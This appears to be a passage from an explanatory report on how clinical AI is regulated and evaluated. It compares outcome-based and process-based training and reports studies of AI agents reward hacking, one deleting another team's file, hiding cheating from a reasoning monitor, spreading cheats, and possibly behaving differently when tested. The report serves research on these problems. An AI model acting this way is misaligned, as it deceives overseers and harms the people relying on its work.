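2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries and guidelines.
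3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation and so avoid relying mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed the third condition in its January 2026 guidance. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options still fails the condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history can qualify for this exception. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device because the decision is urgent, and the FDA reasons that people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine without checking it.

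These conditions cover the type of data, who uses the tool and whether that person can check its advice, but not whether patients do better. The guidance recommends that developers describe the results of their validation studies, but a study that measures only accuracy could satisfy this recommendation.

The FDA published the guidance without first asking for public comments, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. A day later the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

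The FDA has been exploring how to monitor devices after their release. In its 2025 request for comments, it noted that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in practice. It asked how hospitals and companies detect falling performance, what should trigger a closer look, and how they use clinical outcomes when they update a model. The last question comes closest to the end goal, but it is not a requirement. Schabacker says ECRI now has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate devices in real use and is looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

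The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, goes further but does not change any rules. One idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, for example by repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. Companies might not always need to follow patients in a new clinical study before release. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has described a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

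Monitoring that only repeats accuracy tests could miss the harm in the survival example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticized earlier FDA principles and a European Medicines Agency paper for this reason, since both seemed to them to focus on how well a model predicts.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, these include risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and a formal assessment of whether the system complies.

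An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The second date therefore applies to most high-risk clinical tools. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It also allows the European Commission to limit some of the duties where product law already gives equal protection.

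None of the duties on FEDIL's list requires a company to show that patients live longer or recover more often. Some could still help, such as automatic logs, which would let a hospital see who received an alert and what happened next. The hospital needs that information for any study of outcomes. Human oversight is a weaker protection than it sounds, because doctors in the trials often accepted wrong advice. EU medical device law applies alongside the AI Act and has its own rules on clinical evidence.

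### Stricter evidence or faster access

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a device should count as ready only when it has shown a lasting benefit to patients. They blame the shortage of outcome trials partly on financial incentives and partly on regulators clearing devices for being equivalent to existing ones. A company that pays for a large trial risks a disappointing result, while its competitors can sell similar products without one. Applying the same requirement to every company would remove that disadvantage. One good trial run by the manufacturer would also cost less overall than small trials at hundreds of hospitals, which cannot detect a realistic benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that poorer countries often rely on FDA clearance, so untested tools spread to places less able to detect harm.

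The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It acknowledges that rules can be too lax as well as too strict. Its concern about delay is serious because people can die while a company tests a tool that would have saved them. AI models also change so quickly that a trial lasting several years may evaluate a version nobody uses by the time it ends.

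A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new tool has a 30% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths a year, a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year, and a 60% chance of making no difference. Assume also that hospitals would use it for ten years and that a two-year trial would reliably show which of the three is true.

| Policy | Expected deaths compared with knowing the truth from the start |
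|---|---|
| Trial first, then release | 0.3 × 2 × 1,000 = 600 |
| Release now, and nobody ever notices harm | 0.1 × 10 × 1,000 = 1,000 |
| Release now, and monitoring detects harm after three years | 0.1 × 3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Release to a random half of hospitals for two years, then decide | (0.3 + 0.1) × 2 × 500 = 400 |

With these invented numbers, immediate release is better than waiting for a trial if monitoring finds a harmful tool within six years, and worse if it takes longer. A regulator who wants to speed up access therefore has to be confident in the monitoring. The kidney alert trial gives reason to doubt it, because the safety board did not notice the extra deaths at two hospitals even though it had a randomised comparison group. Monitoring that tracks only accuracy would probably be worse at detecting such harm.

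The right rule also depends on the tool. If software only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, the likely harm is a longer wait for other patients, which a hospital can measure within weeks. A model that leads doctors to withhold treatment could cause deaths without any drop in its measured accuracy, so the case for a trial before release is much stronger.

The last row of the table is a compromise in which half the hospitals get the tool at once and the other half serve as the comparison group until the results are in. A regulator could make this a condition of release for tools that influence the treatment of dangerous illnesses. In the United States, the FDA may not have the power to do so. According to Lenz, its ideas for controls after release may need new legislation.

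## Training AI for the end goal or for its own step

Regulators can demand better evidence about a finished tool, but its developers decide much earlier what it learns to do. That decision is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool wants fewer deaths, but the developers have usually trained the tool to predict a label. The medical trials don't show that developers should train it on deaths instead, because a good way to judge a tool is not always a good way to train it.

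### When better parts make a better whole

Improving each part is certain to improve the whole if the parts do not affect each other. Suppose a clinic uses one program to read eye photographs and another to check prescriptions, and staff have time to act on the results of both. The total benefit is the sum of the two programs' benefits, so a better eye program can only raise it, and the two developers can work independently.

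Most steps in care interact. For example, extra flags can make staff less attentive. Developers therefore have to score each change by its effect on the whole process. A tool that flags every case but overwhelms staff then scores lower than one that flags fewer.

Even this comparison works only for one change at a time. Suppose the nurses on a ward have time for only one alert system, and either of two systems would save five more patients a year on its own. With both, the nurses hurry through two lists of alerts and save only three more than with neither. Each system passes when tested alone, but the ward is better off with either one than with both. A hospital therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever it adds or changes a tool.

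### Why fixing one flaw can make things worse

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general version of this problem, the *theory of second best*. If one of the conditions for the best overall result cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. For example, a factory that pollutes a river and has no competitors keeps its price high by producing less than competing firms would. Competition would normally benefit the public, but here it would also increase pollution, and the public could end up worse off.

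The same thing can happen between a tool and its users. Suppose a sepsis tool shows twice the true risk, and doctors have learned to halve its figures. They treat anyone they believe has a risk of at least 10%. One patient has a true risk of 12% and should be treated, and another has a true risk of 6% and should not.

| | Tool shows double the true risk | Tool shows the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors halve the figure | Both decisions right | The 12% patient goes untreated |
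| Doctors take the figure at face value | The 6% patient is treated needlessly | Both decisions right |

If the developer corrects the tool without telling anyone, a patient who needs treatment no longer gets it. Training doctors to trust the old version would also do harm. The hospital has to correct the tool and retrain the doctors at the same time, or leave both as they are until it can.

According to the theory, whether correcting a flaw will help depends on the flaws that remain, so nobody can tell from that flaw alone. This does not imply that corrections usually backfire.

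### Training a model for the team

One response is to train the model for the result that it and its user achieve together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume a user who accepts the model's answer when the model is confident and otherwise solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *β* points. Solving a case costs *λ* points of effort, and the user is right with probability *a*. A rational user accepts an answer if the model's confidence is at least

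*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

For a user who is always right, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user ignores the model's answer, so the model's accuracy makes no difference. Here is an invented example with 100 cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with 95% confidence | 40, of which 38 are right | 60, of which 57 are right |
| Less confident answers | 60, of which 42 are right | 40, of which 20 are right |
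| Model's own accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Cases the user solves | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions by the team | 2 | 3 |
| Team's points | 66 | 74 |

Model B is less accurate but is the better teammate because it saves the user 20 cases of work while adding one more mistake. Its advantage shrinks as the penalty for a mistake grows. If a wrong decision lost more than nine points, the user would no longer accept even answers with 95% confidence, and neither model would be useful.

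Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected points on four real datasets, with a simulated user. In one dataset, the model used hospital records to predict which patients would die in hospital. A simple model's expected score on this task rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the score that the team's decisions would have earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The points earned fell for both types of model on all four datasets.

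The two scores can diverge because expected points depend on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model's confidence in a right answer goes from 80% to 99%, expected points rise, but the user accepts the same answer as before. Training can therefore raise expected points without improving any decision, and can make some decisions worse.

To check whether the training method had simply got stuck, Bansal and colleagues tried every possible setting of a small model, and the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the models that earned the most points, they found better ones for four of six datasets, two of which were artificial. The training score had not led to that better team performance. Real users would add further uncertainty, since they may not follow the rule the researchers assumed.

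### Deciding who handles each case

Developers can also train software to decide when to hand a case to a person, which researchers call *learning to defer*. The software estimates whether it or the person is more likely to be right, and also accounts for the cost of the person's time. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays are ordinary and 20 show lungs altered by earlier surgery.

| Correct readings | 80 ordinary X-rays | 20 unusual X-rays | Total |
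|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Doctor alone | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| Software reads the ordinary ones and defers the rest | 76 | 17 | 93 |

A developer who knows that a doctor will read the unusual X-rays can concentrate on the ordinary ones. If this raised the software's accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 95% to 97% but lowered it on unusual ones from 60% to 40%, the software alone would be right in about 86 of 100 cases instead of 88, but the doctor and software together would be right in about 95 instead of 93. A benchmark that tested only the software would score the new version lower, even though the team would do better with it.

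The arrangement depends on software that recognises an unusual X-ray, a doctor who has time to read it, and records of doctors' past performance. If doctors lose skill because they no longer practise on ordinary cases, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might, the software will keep sending them cases they no longer read as well.

### Rewarding steps or results

Many current AI systems carry out long sequences of actions. Developers can train them by rewarding steps that a judge approves of (*process-based training*) or by rewarding the final result, however the model reached it (*outcome-based training*).

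*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school arithmetic problems. Models trained only on whether the final answer was correct got 23.5% of answers wrong, and models trained to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger. When the final answer was correct, the best model rewarded directly for final answers had still made a mistake in its reasoning 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps.

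Those error rates are rough, because the people who checked the reasoning often disagreed. Faulty reasoning could also be reduced without step-by-step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right, and its scores agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with whether the final answers were right. Using those scores as the reward lowered the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%.

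A correct answer with faulty reasoning is a problem if someone has to rely on the reasoning, such as a pupil learning the method. The fault is also hard to detect, because checking the final answer doesn't reveal it.

Some safety researchers prefer to reward approved steps because outcomes often come too late to be useful for training. If a model is trained to recommend cancer treatment, it might take five years to find out whether a patient survived. Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose prompt antibiotics raise survival in a group of patients from 85% to 90%. Most patients would live and some would die with or without them, so a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the decision was right. By the sample size formula used for the Kenyan trial, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 680 patients treated each way. A judge who knows that antibiotics work can approve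 the decision immediately.

The more serious worry is gaming, because outcome-based training reinforces anything that raises the measured result, including methods nobody intended. An AI system that manages a ward and is rewarded for fewer deaths in hospital could learn to send dying patients home. A judge who reviews each step would reject those discharges. Uesato and colleagues similarly favor steps that people can understand, because understanding them may help people notice deception or manipulation.

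However, the model can learn only what the judge already considers good practice. Donabedian made the same objection to judging doctors by process. The sepsis measure SEP-1 shows that a hospital can follow approved steps more closely without any clear gain in survival. The judge might also fail to recognise a better treatment if the model discovered one.

Later work has not settled on one method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek decided against scoring individual steps, partly because judging whether an intermediate step is right is hard and partly because a model can learn to exploit the scorer. Rewarding final answers suits problems whose answers a computer can check in seconds, but most medical decisions cannot be checked this way.

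Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a compromise the same year. A judge approved each step by how useful it seemed for the final goal, but the model received no reward for the step's later results. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass with ordinary outcome-based training, but not with the compromise. The compromise comes close to scoring each part by its effect on the total, except that the judge has to predict the effect.

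Judges that score individual steps can also be fooled. In another 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

### How often agents cheat on scored tasks

Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to count because people and AI judges both miss cases, so Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits one.

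The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026, this share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

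Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent had done its job well by the obvious measure, the amount of free space, but that measure didn't account for the harm to the other team's work.

Some counts of cheating are probably too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating can miss it. None of the models in those tests were prompted to cheat.

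Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents working in teams were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer who catches a cheat therefore also has to keep other agents from seeing it.

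None of these tests compared training methods, so they cannot show that outcome-based training caused the cheating. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that developers can make cheating rare, at least in scenarios like these. The visible tests are a proxy that a program can check, not the end goal itself, and agents cheat by passing them without achieving that goal. Patients' survival is harder to fake than a test result, but training would still rely on records of survival, which have gaps of their own, such as deaths after patients leave hospital.

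### When building the goal into training backfires

Training on the user's goal can produce a worse tool, even without any cheating. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often penalise missed cases more heavily in training. This seems an obvious way to make the tool reflect the doctor's priorities.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays to compare training an AI for the end goal with training it only to predict. For the first approach, they gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other findings during training. For the second, they trained the model without weights and then applied the same trade-off to its predictions. They judged both approaches by the weighted goal and repeated the comparison for other findings.

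| Finding given extra weight | Weighted loss (lower is better): weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Value of final decisions (higher is better): weights in training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

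For pneumonia, the neutrally trained model had a 7% lower loss on the goal the other model was trained for. The final decisions improved less often, and for two of the four findings they did not improve at all. Autor and colleagues had expected this, because a somewhat better probability often leads to the same decision.

They explain the result by separating two things that training does. The model has to *learn* what distinguishes an X-ray with pneumonia from one without it, and it has to *choose* an answer given what it has learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning. With only two possible answers, a model that has estimated the true probability *q* minimises its weighted loss by reporting

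99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

| True probability of pneumonia | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer without weights | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Best answer with weights | 50% | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

With the weights, the model should give almost the same answer for a patient with a 50% probability as for one with a 90% probability, because telling them apart hardly reduces its training loss.

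A hospital can get the cautious decisions it wants from the neutral model by lowering the threshold for acting. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the hospital should act on any probability above 1%, as in the net benefit formula. It can also change the threshold later without retraining the model.

The priorities still have to be applied at some stage. When Autor and colleagues used the neutral model's predictions without adjustment, the predictions did worse on the weighted goal than those of the model trained with weights. They also note that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn about very small or very large probabilities, so weighted training could conceivably work better for some easy problems. They studied only classification, not systems that act over many steps. Their weights describe how serious each kind of error is, so the experiment did not test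 training on what happened to patients.

### Judging by the goal without training on it

Autor and colleagues trained both models differently but judged them by the same goal, which revealed the better one. Bansal and colleagues also found the weakness in their training score by counting the points that decisions earned. A measure used for evaluation has to rank a few finished tools correctly, while one used for training has to show, over many thousands of examples, which small changes would make the model better.

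Patient outcomes are much better for evaluating a model than for training it. A trial with 10,000 patients might clearly answer one question, such as whether fewer patients die when doctors use the tool, but the same results would be a poor guide to which of the model's millions of internal settings to change. Labels on X-rays are a worse measure of what the hospital wants, but they give a clear signal for every image.

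A sensible approach is to train the tool on accurate labels or approved steps, add the hospital's priorities afterwards, and then test whether the tool and its users together improve patient outcomes. If the trial shows no benefit, the developers might need a different label or threshold, or the hospital might need to change who receives the alert.

Evaluation becomes a slow kind of training if developers repeat it often enough. Suppose they run separate trials of 20 useless versions, each with a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than no tool. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%, so they should test the best-scoring version again on new patients before relying on it. Choosing among 20 versions still leaves far less room for exploiting a faulty measure than training on it directly, because nobody adjusts the model's settings to raise the score.

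Training on outcomes makes sense when the result arrives quickly, is easy to measure and is hard to fake, because it can find methods that no judge would have suggested. Automated insulin delivery comes close to meeting these conditions. But an experimental dose can injure a patient, so developers would want to do most of the training in a simulator.

### Whether the pattern extends to software

Software development offers a test outside medicine because it also involves a series of steps, and AI has greatly changed the early ones. A programmer writes code, saves each set of changes as a *commit*, and then opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. Eventually the team publishes a release for users.

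The randomised evidence mostly concerns the early steps of the process. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that those given an AI tool that suggests code completed 26% more tasks. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, and completing a task is only a step towards a useful product.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further. The study, of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

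| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally to begin with, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

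output = [½ × (AI work)⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output starts at 1. Doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both kinds of work would double output. This example assumes equal weights, and the full model has several such steps in a row. A limiting step in a hospital has a similar but stricter effect, because faster reports add no scans if the scanner is full.

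The gain disappeared at a later step. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had not yet found them. They did not cover software that companies write for their own use, and none of the comparisons was randomised.

### A firm that doubled its output

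*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose results seem at first to contradict this. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Colleagues accepted nearly as large a share as before, and the share that later had to be reversed did not rise.

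The two studies agree on pull requests, the step they both measured, which also more than doubled in the GitHub data. The increase fell short of doubling only at later steps, in projects and releases, which He and colleagues did not measure. He and colleagues also estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 46%. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI, because it occurred across all developers at the same time.

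Because people may game a public target, He and colleagues checked whether developers had done so. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. Routine maintenance did not take up a larger share of the work, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers apparently did produce more code, though these checks cannot show whether the code was worth having.

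The company identified code review as the limiting step, in the sense used for hospitals, and kept up with the extra code by automating much of that review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

It is uncertain whether that was safe. A reversal indicates a serious mistake that was noticed quickly. Code that works today but is hard to maintain, or that nobody in the company understands, could cause trouble much later without ever being reversed. Reversals per developer also rose, though more slowly than pull requests.

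Human review has become less common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

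Some newer coding tests measure whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's change, not only whether the change passes automated checks. This is better because a maintainer can reject code that passes every check but makes the program harder to work on. However, it still evaluates only a step, since a maintainer can approve an excellent change to an app that nobody uses.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

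In software, gains also shrink along a chain of steps, but software is a poor guide to how much harm to expect in medicine. A company can reverse a bad change within minutes, while a hospital cannot undo a missed dose. Programmers can also run the same test a thousand times under identical conditions, whereas no two patients are identical and many recover or die whatever the doctor does.

The goals also differ, because a longer life is clearly worth having, while more software releases are valuable only if people need the software. A fall in the number of apps might be good if the remaining ones were better. The app marketplaces come closest to measuring value, but use is only a proxy for it, since people can spend hours on an app they would rather not have.

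For alignment, the biggest difference is between a tool that predicts and an agent that acts. The Epic Sepsis Model predicted roughly what its developers had trained it to predict, and the difficulties came from the choice of label and from how hospitals used the result. An agent may also get around its instructions, for example by editing the tests it is supposed to pass, and the medical trials hardly address that problem. They do offer a method for studying it, which is to assign the agent at random and measure what happens to the people it is meant to serve. But an agent, unlike a sepsis score, could recognise the trial as a test, behave differently during it, and still cause harm later.
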